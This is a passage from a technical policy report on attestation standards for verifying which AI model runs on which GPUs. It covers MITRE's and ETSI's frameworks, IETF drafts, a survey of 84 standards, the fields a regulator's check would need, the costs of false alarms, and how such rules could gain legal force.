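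### What MITRE's framework adds for GPUs and models

The framework's guidance on GPUs is informative (non-binding), although one passage uses the word "MUST". Each GPU would produce its own report, and a single failed GPU would fail the whole server. The server would also report how many GPUs it has and the result for each.

Spina and colleagues link the GPU's evidence to the processor's by deriving both nonces from the same inputs, including the verifier's challenge and the public key for the user's encrypted connection. This prevents an operator from reusing a GPU report from another session. It does not by itself prevent the relay attack described earlier, because an approved GPU in another building could still sign the correct nonce.

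For AI models, the draft recommends a signed manifest covering the weights, settings, tokenizer, the files containing system prompts and safety filters, and a list of outside databases the model may consult. The manifest addresses changes that a hash of the weights alone would miss, such as when an operator keeps an approved model but removes the safety filter that evaluators tested with it.

Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at start-up unacceptably slow. They instead use authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. At PAL\*M's hashing speed, 100 gigabytes would take about three minutes, which many long-running services could tolerate.

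The choice of method matters more to a regulator than to the model's owner, who encrypted the file and knows what is in it. The regulator has the evaluator's hash of the unencrypted weights, but the framework records a digest of the encrypted file. The two won't match, and encrypting the same weights with a different key changes the digest. Someone the regulator trusts would have to certify that the encrypted file contains the tested model.

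### Whose verdict it is

In MITRE's design, the verifier runs inside or next to the protected environment and sends out only a signed verdict. This keeps details of the machine private and avoids exporting gigabytes of memory data every minute, but it also means an outsider cannot repeat the comparison. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a misconfigured verifier could sign false passes, and suggest including a hash of the verifier's policy in the evidence.

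They also require each piece of evidence to identify any intermediary between the chip and the party relying on the evidence. The signatures may lead directly to the chip manufacturer's main key, or pass through a service run by either the cloud provider or the manufacturer. One server can use more than one of these routes. For instance, its processor evidence may lead directly to the manufacturer's key while its GPU evidence comes from Nvidia's verification service. A customer who distrusts the cloud provider could then reject evidence that depends on the provider's service.

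This disclosure partly addresses the earlier concern that identical tokens could represent very different levels of assurance. But even the strictest setting requires trusting the chip manufacturer, and the framework relies on the cloud provider's security staff to guard against physical attacks. A treaty partner could not accept either assumption.

The framework describes the needs of the cloud provider, the customer who rents its machines, the company that runs the application and the end user, but not those of a regulator. The company that runs the application sets the rules for how it behaves at runtime, and shares control of the approved software list with the platform's vendor. The vendor's entries take priority, so a dishonest customer cannot approve an altered operating system. A regulator could use the same arrangement to protect the hash of an approved model, but the draft does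 not give regulators that role.

### Work in progress elsewhere

Spina and colleagues had planned to use two IETF formats that were still drafts when they wrote, CoRIM for reference values and Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI), which gives a verifier a common way to report its conclusions. An AR4SI result can rate subjects such as hardware, configuration and running software separately, rather than giving a single pass or fail. A key broker could then require a good rating for hardware but accept a warning about configuration. The MITRE draft also leaves training across several servers to future work, so it does not yet cover the 1,024-accelerator job.

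The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has examined how to attach attestation to an encrypted internet connection so that users can know the attested machine is the one receiving their prompts. According to Spina and colleagues, the consortium's attestation group formally proved that some methods that put the evidence in the connection's opening exchange are vulnerable to relay attacks.

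MITRE's framework requires the evidence to contain a commitment to the machine's public key for the connection. The user's software checks this commitment against the key it receives. In many services, however, a load balancer decrypts traffic before distributing it among servers, so the software receives the load balancer's key and the check fails. This problem affects most real deployments, by the draft's estimate. An operator can switch to a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it, or create a second encrypted channel inside the first.

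ISO/IEC's work on AI is more relevant to records than to chips. ETSI refers to ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging by AI systems, for the definition of an AI-related log. For bills of materials, it refers to CycloneDX and SPDX, two existing formats for listing software components. Standards from DMTF and the Open Compute Project can apply to accelerators as they do to other server components, as Nvidia's use of SPDM shows, but they do not identify the model an accelerator is running.

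### A survey of 84 standards

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) collects 84 standards from 19 organisations and assesses how well they could support the verification of AI workloads. It rates 46 of them as highly relevant. The survey came from a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

The most quoted result is likely to be that only 12 standards, or 14 per cent, apply to GPUs. The full breakdown is less bleak:

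| Hardware covered | Standards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind of accelerator | 47 | 56% |
| Mainly CPUs | 19 | 23% |
| GPUs | 12 | 14% |
| AI in particular | 6 | 7% |

Standards for accelerators in general can also apply to GPUs, so up to 59 of the 84 standards could be useful for GPUs. Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless treats the 14 per cent as evidence of a critical gap. The number of standards is also a poor measure of what they cover. GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices, contributed 17 standards, more than any other organisation, but the survey rated only about a quarter of them as highly relevant. PCI-SIG contributed four, all rated highly relevant.

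The survey concluded that existing standards do not adequately support checks on running workloads, but its finding of only one standard for runtime protection is weak evidence for this. Its definition of runtime protection covers hardware that blocks attacks such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory. MITRE's repeated checks are a form of attestation, which the survey counts separately and for which it found 28 standards. The conclusion may still be correct, since Ruiloba Portilla also reports that processors differ in whether they can attest after launch.

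Two PCI-SIG specifications can secure the connection between a protected environment on the processor and a GPU, though neither is specific to GPUs. TDISP lets a virtual machine inspect a device before accepting it, and IDE encrypts the traffic between them. For the connection itself, these specifications contradict the survey's claim that no standard specifically governs the secure channel between the protected environment and the GPU's memory.

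The claim is more accurate beyond the PCIe connection. The GPU's manufacturer largely decides how the chip protects data in its own memory, and PCI-SIG's encryption does not cover NVLink. A particular server also may not use what the specification supports, as the continued use of bounce buffers on Blackwell showed.

These errors may reflect how the survey was made. Ruiloba Portilla used Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to find the standards, and AI tools to classify them and rate their relevance. A person checked the classifications, but Ruiloba Portilla also relied on AI tools to assess what the standards could support, with questions such as whether any standard could help with a particular task. The search could have missed standards, and different prompts might have produced different percentages. The survey is useful as a reading list, but governments should not use its percentages to decide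 where to direct money or attention.

It also found no standard for using a trusted execution environment to make tamper-evident logs of server activity. The documents published since fit that finding. ETSI has proposed protecting AI logs with hashes and Merkle trees, but only in an informative annex.

### Which bodies could give a rule force

A standard binds no one until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. The standards bodies differ in who writes their documents and how easily a government could adopt them.

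| Body | Who takes part | Openness | Example of its pace | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Over 900 organisations from more than 60 countries | Members write the standards, and anyone can read them free | 29 months from the first draft of its AI platform specification to publication | Can write standards that support EU law |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Most standards are for sale | About two years from the first TPM 2.0 release to the international standard | Governments often cite its standards, and trade rules favour them |
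| IETF | Individuals, with no formal membership | Anyone can join the discussion and read the results free | EAT was a draft in 2022 and final in 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST | Agency staff and invited companies | Anyone can comment on drafts | 45 days for comments on its 2026 draft | Voluntary for companies unless a law or contract cites it |
| Trusted Computing Group | Member companies | Free to read, with public review of some drafts | Part 2 of its framework entered review in March 2026 | Voluntary, though ISO/IEC adopted its TPM standard |
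| DMTF and Open Compute Project | Mainly member companies | Free to read | The Open Compute Project revised its attestation requirements after 31 months | Voluntary, but buyers can put them in contracts |
| PCI-SIG | Member companies | Non-members generally have to buy the specifications | Two years between IDE and TDISP | Voluntary, but products need them to work together |
| MITRE's group | MITRE and two companies | Public review | Two months from a first threat model to a public draft | None |

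MITRE's small group moved fastest and produced the most detailed rules for repeated checks, but it has the least authority to impose them. ETSI took longer but has a formal route into European law. In its announcement, ETSI says the new specification supports compliance with the EU's AI Act.

That support has limits. Under the AI Act, a company is legally presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI published its platform requirements as a technical specification, which has a lower status than a European standard. It could later turn them into a European standard, as it did with its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, but if it kept the present wording, a platform could still conform without remote attestation.

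Large chip and cloud companies have an advantage in nearly all these bodies because they can pay staff to attend meetings for years. The IETF has open membership and charges no membership fee, but participants still have to fund an engineer's time. A regulator that wants evidence about models as well as firmware would probably have to send its own engineers or pay for independent ones.

ISO/IEC has an advantage for a treaty because national bodies from both the United States and China take part. Its committees could agree on a format for evidence and on what each claim means, but they could not settle which manufacturer's keys the two governments should trust, since that depends on inspections and political agreement. A domestic regulator could move sooner by citing an existing specification and making some recommendations mandatory, starting with ETSI's advice to verify a model before deployment.

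## What a standard would still have to define, as of December 2026

A regulator relying on the existing specifications would have to write part of the check itself. In the running example, a government agency must decide whether a developer may serve an evaluated model on 1,024 accelerators in another country.

### The check in full

Suppose the accelerators are Nvidia GPUs in 128 servers, each running one protected virtual machine. The table lists the fields an automatic decision would need. A field counts as specified only if a final, published specification defines it.

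| Field | Value in the example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A random number from the verifier | Specified (SPDM, EAT) |
| Device identity | A certificate and unique identifier for each device | Specified (SPDM, DICE, EAT) |
| Firmware | A hash and version number for each device | Specified (SPDM, EAT) |
| Debugging | Off | Specified (EAT) |
| Link between GPU and virtual machine | Confirmed for every GPU | Specified for hardware that supports TDISP, otherwise one vendor only |
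| Expected firmware | The current signed reference file | One vendor only, since each publishes its own |
| GPU's confidential mode | Fully on | One vendor only (Nvidia) |
| Location | An approved country | One vendor only (Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence) |
| Device list | 1,024 named GPUs in 128 named servers | Undefined |
| Model | The hash of the evaluators' manifest | Undefined |
| Derivation | None, or a permitted conversion | Undefined |
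| Policy | A name and version | Undefined |
| Validity | Ten minutes | Expiry field specified, length undefined |
| Assurance level | Level 2 of 3 | Undefined |

The agency's acceptance policy could then have six conditions:

1. All the evidence contains the verifier's nonce, and no result is more than ten minutes old.
2. The devices match the registered list exactly, with no duplicates, and are in an approved country.
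3. Every device runs firmware with a current reference value, with debugging off and the GPUs' confidential mode on.
4. Each GPU has an encrypted session with the virtual machine that reports it.
5. The serving program is on the approved list and loads only the model in the evaluators' manifest.
6. The verifier belongs to neither the developer nor the cloud operator.

If all six hold, the verifier signs a result such as this:

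```
decision         admit
job              0417
devices          1,024 expected, 1,024 passed
model manifest   9f2c...71ab
policy           agency start check, version 3
verifier         independent laboratory
assurance        level 2
issued           09:00
expires          09:10
```

A key broker outside the cluster checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, it releases the model key to all 128 virtual machines. Otherwise, the model stays encrypted.

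The agency could build this today for one cloud and one make of GPU. A second agency with the same aims would choose different field names and rules, and the operator would need separate software for each agency.

Location may be the first of the one-vendor fields to get a common format. Addepalli and Birkholz (2026) point out in *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* that current methods check a machine's software and location separately, and that neither check is sufficient alone. The working group behind RFC 9334 had adopted their proposal by November 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page. It had also adopted a format for location results, which the IETF says works with any method of measuring location.

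### Dividing the work

Eight definitions are missing or incomplete. The table suggests who could supply each one, and what vendors and operators would have to do.

| Missing definition | Best-placed body | What vendors must expose | What operators must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific claims | IETF, with the Open Source Security Foundation for the manifest | A signed field that can hold a manifest's hash | A serving program that hashes every file it loads |
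| Identity of derived models | NIST or another national body that evaluates models | Evidence from the machine that made the conversion | Conversions inside a protected machine |
| Complete device list | Trusted Computing Group | A signed parts list for each server | A register of the servers and GPUs in each job |
| Reference values | IETF for the format, Open Compute Project for the deadlines | Signed files before new firmware ships, and dates for withdrawing old versions | A local copy, and a record of which version each check used |
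| Policy language | Confidential Computing Consortium | Fixed names and meanings for each status | Software that applies the policy and logs its version |
| Validity | IETF for the rules, each relying party for the length | Attestation fast enough to repeat | Renewal before results expire |
| Assurance levels | ISO/IEC | Designs and sample chips for laboratories | Site audits and access records |
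| Conformance tests | NIST, which already runs a testing scheme for cryptographic products | Test devices with deliberate faults | The full set of tests after each update |

### Naming the model

Messous (2026) points out in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* that the EAT standard has no claims specific to AI. Messous, who works for Huawei, proposed 13 such claims, including a model identifier, a model hash and an identifier for the training data. In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposed a different set of claims for receipts that a protected machine signs after each answer.

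The two proposals are incompatible. Messous's model hash covers the weights and architecture, while Tsyrulnikov's covers only the weights, so one model would have two hashes. Software that follows Tsyrulnikov's format must reject any claim it does not recognise, so a developer could not put both hashes in one token. Messous assumes a standard way of arranging a model's files before hashing them but does not provide one.

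Messous's and Tsyrulnikov's drafts are both individual proposals that the IETF working group has not adopted. Messous's draft expired in August 2026 with its security section still empty. Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's protected virtual machines but not GPUs. The July version of that draft describes a receipt as evidence that a verifier still has to judge. The IETF list for late November includes two more proposals, one on admitting models for use and the other on tying answers to the program that produced them.

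A check before deployment could rely on a single claim, the hash of the signed manifest. Intel's attestation report already has a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data. The serving program could fill it with a hash of the nonce, its public key and the manifest's hash. The verifier would know all three values and could recompute the result. The obstacle is agreeing on what the manifest must list. A developer may want to leave out a safety filter that changes every day, while a regulator may consider the filter part of what the evaluators tested.

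A standard would also need a rule for converted models. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signatures that covers a model's weights, quantization and deployment. As with the earlier prototypes, someone still has to decide whether the old test result applies to the converted model.

A standard could permit a conversion if scores on named tests fall by no more than two points. The 4-bit model that Schnabl and colleagues ran scored 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit version on a knowledge test, so it would need a new evaluation. The named tests also have to include safety tests, because a model could become more willing to answer dangerous questions while its knowledge score stayed the same. Evaluators are better placed than chip engineers to choose the tests. Their main obstacle is a lack of evidence about which conversions preserve a model's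 safety behaviour.

### Showing that no device is missing

Today, a verifier that wants to check a whole server collects a separate signed response from each device and works out for itself how the devices fit together. Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, propose one signed token per server. The three engineers work for Microsoft and Nvidia. Their design has four steps:

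1. The verifier sends one nonce, and each device includes it in the evidence it signs.
2. Software on the server collects the evidence and labels each piece, for example "env.gpu.0" for the first GPU.
3. The server's root of trust signs a token with its own measurements, the nonce and a hash of each labelled piece.
4. The verifier checks the token's signature, recomputes the hashes and checks each device's own signature.

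The example job would then produce 128 tokens. The collecting software cannot forge evidence because it lacks the devices' keys, but it can leave a device out. If it drops one GPU before the root of trust signs, the token is still valid but covers only the other seven.

To catch this, the verifier needs a signed list of what the server should contain. Sun and colleagues call this list a platform composition endorsement and leave it to a separate specification. They also leave out proof that a GPU is physically in the server that reports it, so the relay attack remains possible without further protection.

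Their token is meant for the operator. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) covers the customer's side by defining a format for evidence from a GPU or other device that joins a protected virtual machine. The working group has since adopted the profile.

Repairs make it hard to keep a parts list reliable. The server's manufacturer can sign the first list, but if technicians replace 1 per cent of the example's GPUs in a month, about ten GPUs change and up to ten servers need new lists. An operator that signs its own updates could remove a GPU from the record and use it elsewhere. The manufacturer or an outside registrar would therefore have to countersign each change, and the old GPU's identity should stay on a list of devices to account for.

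### Publishing and withdrawing reference values

CoRIM, the common format for reference values, is nearly finished. In November 2026 it was in last call, when working group members make their final comments. The group had planned to reach that stage almost three years earlier, in December 2023, according to the IETF.

Verifiers will still need software for each vendor's profile of CoRIM. Intel has drafted one, and *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Fossati, 2026) sets out the reference values and keys for Arm's protected environments. Another IETF draft, on how a verifier requests CoRIM files, is at an earlier stage.

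A shared format also does not set a deadline for acting on a withdrawal. If Nvidia withdraws a firmware version that all 1,024 GPUs are running and the verifier applies the change at once, the whole job fails, and so do any spare GPUs with the same firmware. A standard could reduce the disruption by giving each version one of three statuses: current, acceptable until a stated date, or rejected immediately. Vendors would use immediate rejection only for versions with flaws that attackers were already exploiting or could easily exploit.

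Vendors and regulators may disagree about which status to give a flaw. If a vendor announces a withdrawal before operators have installed the update, attackers can learn which machines to target, so the vendor may prefer to wait. The Open Compute Project is a good place to negotiate the deadlines because cloud companies and their suppliers take part.

### One policy for several verifiers

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have drafted a common format for attestation results from an Intel protected virtual machine with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The format is meant to let a relying party read results from different verifiers without custom software. It includes a field for whether all the components are bound together, which can be true, false or unknown.

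The draft's sample token shows why a common format is not enough. Its overall status is "affirming", a positive verdict, but it also lists Intel's firmware as "OutOfDate", with two security advisories. Two groups of GPU measurements also have no match in Nvidia's reference files.

The sample is only an illustration, and its issue date is three years before the token becomes valid. But a key broker that checked only the overall status would release the model key, while one that also checked the details might refuse. The token can include the name of the policy that produced the verdict, such as "tdx-default-v1", but this field is optional and does not contain the policy's rules.

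Several programming languages for access rules already exist, but a standard would still have to define the terms used in policies, including "out of date" and "unmatched", so that they mean the same thing everywhere. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Birkholz, Hardjono and colleagues, 2021) began work on a common vocabulary of this kind, which was still a draft five years later. Agreement is difficult partly because a strict definition of "out of date" would make some vendors' installed hardware fail verification.

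Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink, but a model too large for one GPU has to share data this way. Under their all-or-nothing rule, every component must pass before the relying party releases a secret. This rule suits the example job, but the profile would need new rules for a model spread across eight GPUs.

### How long a pass lasts

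The sample token is valid for eight hours. If Nvidia rejected a firmware version five minutes after the verifier issued the token, a broker that checked only the expiry time could accept the result for another seven hours and 55 minutes. The repeated checks in MITRE's draft would respond within minutes, but they apply to a running workload, not to a token presented to a broker.

A ten-minute limit, as in the example policy, leaves less time for a state to change. But the operator must then collect results from all 128 servers within ten minutes, or the earliest will expire before the last arrives. A standard should therefore count the time from the verifier's first nonce and require a broker to check for withdrawals just before it releases a key.

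Long jobs need a separate limit for renewal. Renewing every eight hours for 30 days means 90 rounds, or 92,160 checks across 1,024 devices. If one check in 100,000 wrongly fails a healthy device, the job has about a 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Hourly renewal would produce about seven false alarms. The relying party should choose the interval, since a bank protecting its own model and a regulator enforcing a rule will tolerate different delays.

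### Assurance levels and conformance tests

An assurance level would state what kind of attacker a result is meant to withstand. Three levels would separate the main uses:

- **Level 1** covers attacks through software. The manufacturer's own keys, reference values and verifier are enough.
- **Level 2** adds an independent verifier and an audited data centre, to protect against employees with physical access.
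- **Level 3** is for rival states. It requires reference values that both sides have agreed on, inspected enclosures and evidence from outside the chip.

The level cannot come from the device itself. A laboratory would certify the hardware design, an auditor would certify the site, and the verifier would include both certificates in its result. ISO/IEC could define the levels because national bodies from rival states take part in its work. Laboratories test slowly and firmware changes often, so the standard would need to specify which updates require a new test.

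Conformance tests would check the verifier as well as the devices. A tester would submit evidence with known faults and see whether the verifier rejected it. For the example policy, the tests should include an old nonce, a server that reports seven of its eight GPUs, two reports from one GPU, withdrawn firmware and a manifest with one altered hash. They should also include unusual but valid evidence, because otherwise a verifier that rejected everything would pass.

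Tsyrulnikov's draft offers a small model for conformance tests. It lists categories of invalid receipt and describes two programs, written in different languages, for testing whether implementations agree. Tests for a whole cluster would be much more expensive, and vendors may be reluctant to supply GPUs that run deliberately faulty firmware. A cheaper start would be a public collection of recorded evidence, both valid and faulty, that anyone could run through a verifier.

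### What false alarms cost

At the earlier example's error rate of one in 1,000 per device, all 1,024 accelerators pass only 36 per cent of the time. At one in 10,000, they pass 90 per cent. If the operator had to repeat the whole check after any failure, the higher error rate would cause an average of 1.8 failed attempts before a success. If each failed attempt took an hour, the higher rate would waste an average of about 1,830 accelerator-hours, and the lower rate about 110.

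Larger machines need checks with lower error rates. With 8,000 accelerators, a size in the range the Trusted Computing Group describes, the whole machine would start only 45 per cent of the time if each accelerator's check wrongly failed once in 10,000 attempts.

The group wants nearly all failures to reflect real problems, so that an operator can justify scrapping a machine that fails. Whether they do depends partly on how common real problems are. If one accelerator in 10,000 has altered firmware and the check catches every one, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only one failure in 11 is genuine. For nine failures in ten to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 90,000.

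Retries help if a false alarm has a temporary cause. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, one retry reduces the rate to one in a million, and all 1,024 accelerators then pass 99.9 per cent of the time. A missing reference file, however, will cause the same failure on every attempt. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause like this, a retry raises the chance that all 1,024 pass to only about 90 per cent.

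Spare servers can cover most of the remaining failures. Even without retries, four spares would raise the chance of having 128 good servers from 36 per cent to 99.6 per cent if failures are independent. Four servers contain 32 GPUs, which would cost $960,000 at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assumed.

The right response depends on what the verifier found:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
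| No reply, or a network timeout | Retry the same device with a new nonce, up to three times |
| No reference value or certificate status | Use a recent local copy if the policy allows it, and otherwise wait for the vendor |
| Firmware with a known flaw | Install the update and attest again |
| Unknown firmware | Isolate the server, bring in a spare and keep the evidence |
| A duplicate identity, or a device that is not on the list | Stop the job and tell the agency |

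The log should include every attempt. Otherwise an operator could replace a failed GPU before retrying, and the agency would never learn that a device with unknown firmware had been in the cluster.

An operator also needs a way to appeal a failed check. A second verifier could repeat the check with the original evidence, reference values and policy, within a fixed time such as 24 hours. Nobody should scrap the hardware before the repeat check is finished. If the vendor's reference file was wrong, the vendor would correct it for every customer. In urgent cases the agency could sign an override that names the device and expires within days. The operator should not be able to sign overrides, because it earns money from each job that starts.

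### Companies that check their own products

The result format from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia takes its verdict on the GPU from Nvidia's own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Fleet Intelligence. An outside verifier would make it harder for Nvidia to overlook a failure, but it would still use Nvidia's keys and reference values. Full independence would require someone outside Nvidia to examine the firmware behind those values.

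Having two verifiers check each device gives more assurance but adds false alarms. If each verifier wrongly failed one device in 1,000, independently of the other, the chance of 1,024 sound GPUs all passing would fall from 36 per cent with one verifier to 13 per cent with two. A better rule would have the second verifier recheck only a random sample of devices and every device that failed the first check. The IETF group has a draft on using several verifiers, but the relying party would still have to decide what to do when they disagree.

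Secret firmware limits what any verifier can learn. The Trusted Computing Group suggests two ways to make a hash more informative. An auditor can examine the software once and let all customers rely on the result, which spreads the cost. Or the vendor can publish the finished program in an open repository and record it in a public log, so anyone can inspect it. A vendor that wants to protect its designs will probably prefer the audit. In that case, the standard should require the auditor to sign the hash of the exact version it examined.

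Operators that build their own chips, as Google does, have an even larger conflict of interest. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a serial number can assure a customer that the promised machine is running the workload, but only if the operator accurately reports which machine that is. An operator that builds its own chips could record each chip's certificate in a public log when the chip is made. Any identity it invented later would then appear as a late entry, though the log would not reveal chips that the operator never recorded.

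Chips are slow to design, and new accelerators take years to displace older ones. The first edition of a standard should therefore require from the chip only evidence that existing chips can sign, and add the rest through firmware and server software. Later editions could require new circuits, with several years' notice.

National rules may cause the formats to diverge. Sun and colleagues permit only one signature algorithm and one hash algorithm, which simplifies testing and prevents an attacker from substituting a weak one. But this would exclude a country that requires its own algorithms, as China does for some uses. A standard could instead approve a short list of algorithms while keeping the claims identical. Engineers from Huawei, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have all submitted their drafts to the IETF, so the work so far is at least within one standards body.

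### A profile or a new standard

The missing definitions could go into one new standard, or into a profile that selects options from SPDM, EAT, CoRIM and the other specifications and fills the gaps between them. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) described the current technology as a patchwork that would need both research and standards to cover a whole data centre.

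A single standard would be easier to cite in law and easier for a laboratory to test, but it would repeat work that vendors have already built into their products. Nvidia's GPUs already use SPDM, and a new protocol with the same function would require new firmware without giving the agency any more information. A single standard would probably also take years to develop, as ETSI's platform specification did.

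A profile would be quicker, but it would depend on documents that keep changing. CoRIM and the two formats for results are still drafts, and a profile that cited them now would have to name exact versions. Some of the documents, such as PCI-SIG's specifications, are not free to read. Others, such as the Open Compute Project's requirements, are unclearly worded, so the profile would have to restate every requirement the agency relies on.

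The case is stronger for a profile supplemented by a few new documents. A profile can handle the claims, reference values, policy terms and time limits because the underlying formats exist, at least as drafts. The rules for derived models, the server's parts list and the assurance levels need new documents because selecting from current options would not produce them. The conformance tests could cover the finished parts first and add the others as they are completed.

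### Law, procurement or customer demand

Aarne argues that governments need precise standards before they can mandate verification or reach agreements about it. The Chip Security Act requires a mechanism first and leaves the Commerce Department to decide what counts as one. An amendment that Representative Huizenga of Michigan (2026) drafted in June would instead have the department assess possible mechanisms and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. Incentives would put less pressure on vendors but carry less risk of writing an immature design into law.

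Customers already pay for part of the check because they want proof that a cloud operator cannot read their models. This gives vendors a reason to support device identities, firmware measurements and encrypted links. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. The study drew on just over 20 people, and several of its authors work for a company that sells security audits, a conflict of interest they disclose.

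Customer demand is unlikely to produce the fields that only a regulator needs. A developer knows which model it loaded, so it has no reason to pay for proof that the model matches an evaluator's copy. It also does not need an outside party to confirm that the operator has listed every GPU in the building.

Government procurement could fill some of this gap. An agency that rents accelerators for its own models could require the six conditions in its contract, name the exact hardware and firmware, and publish how often the check wrongly failed a workload. The supplier would have to build the missing parts to win the contract, and a failed check would delay only that agency's job. A contract would not bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, so a rule for all frontier models would still need a law. Legislators could base its error limits and appeal deadlines on the results of those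 contracts.
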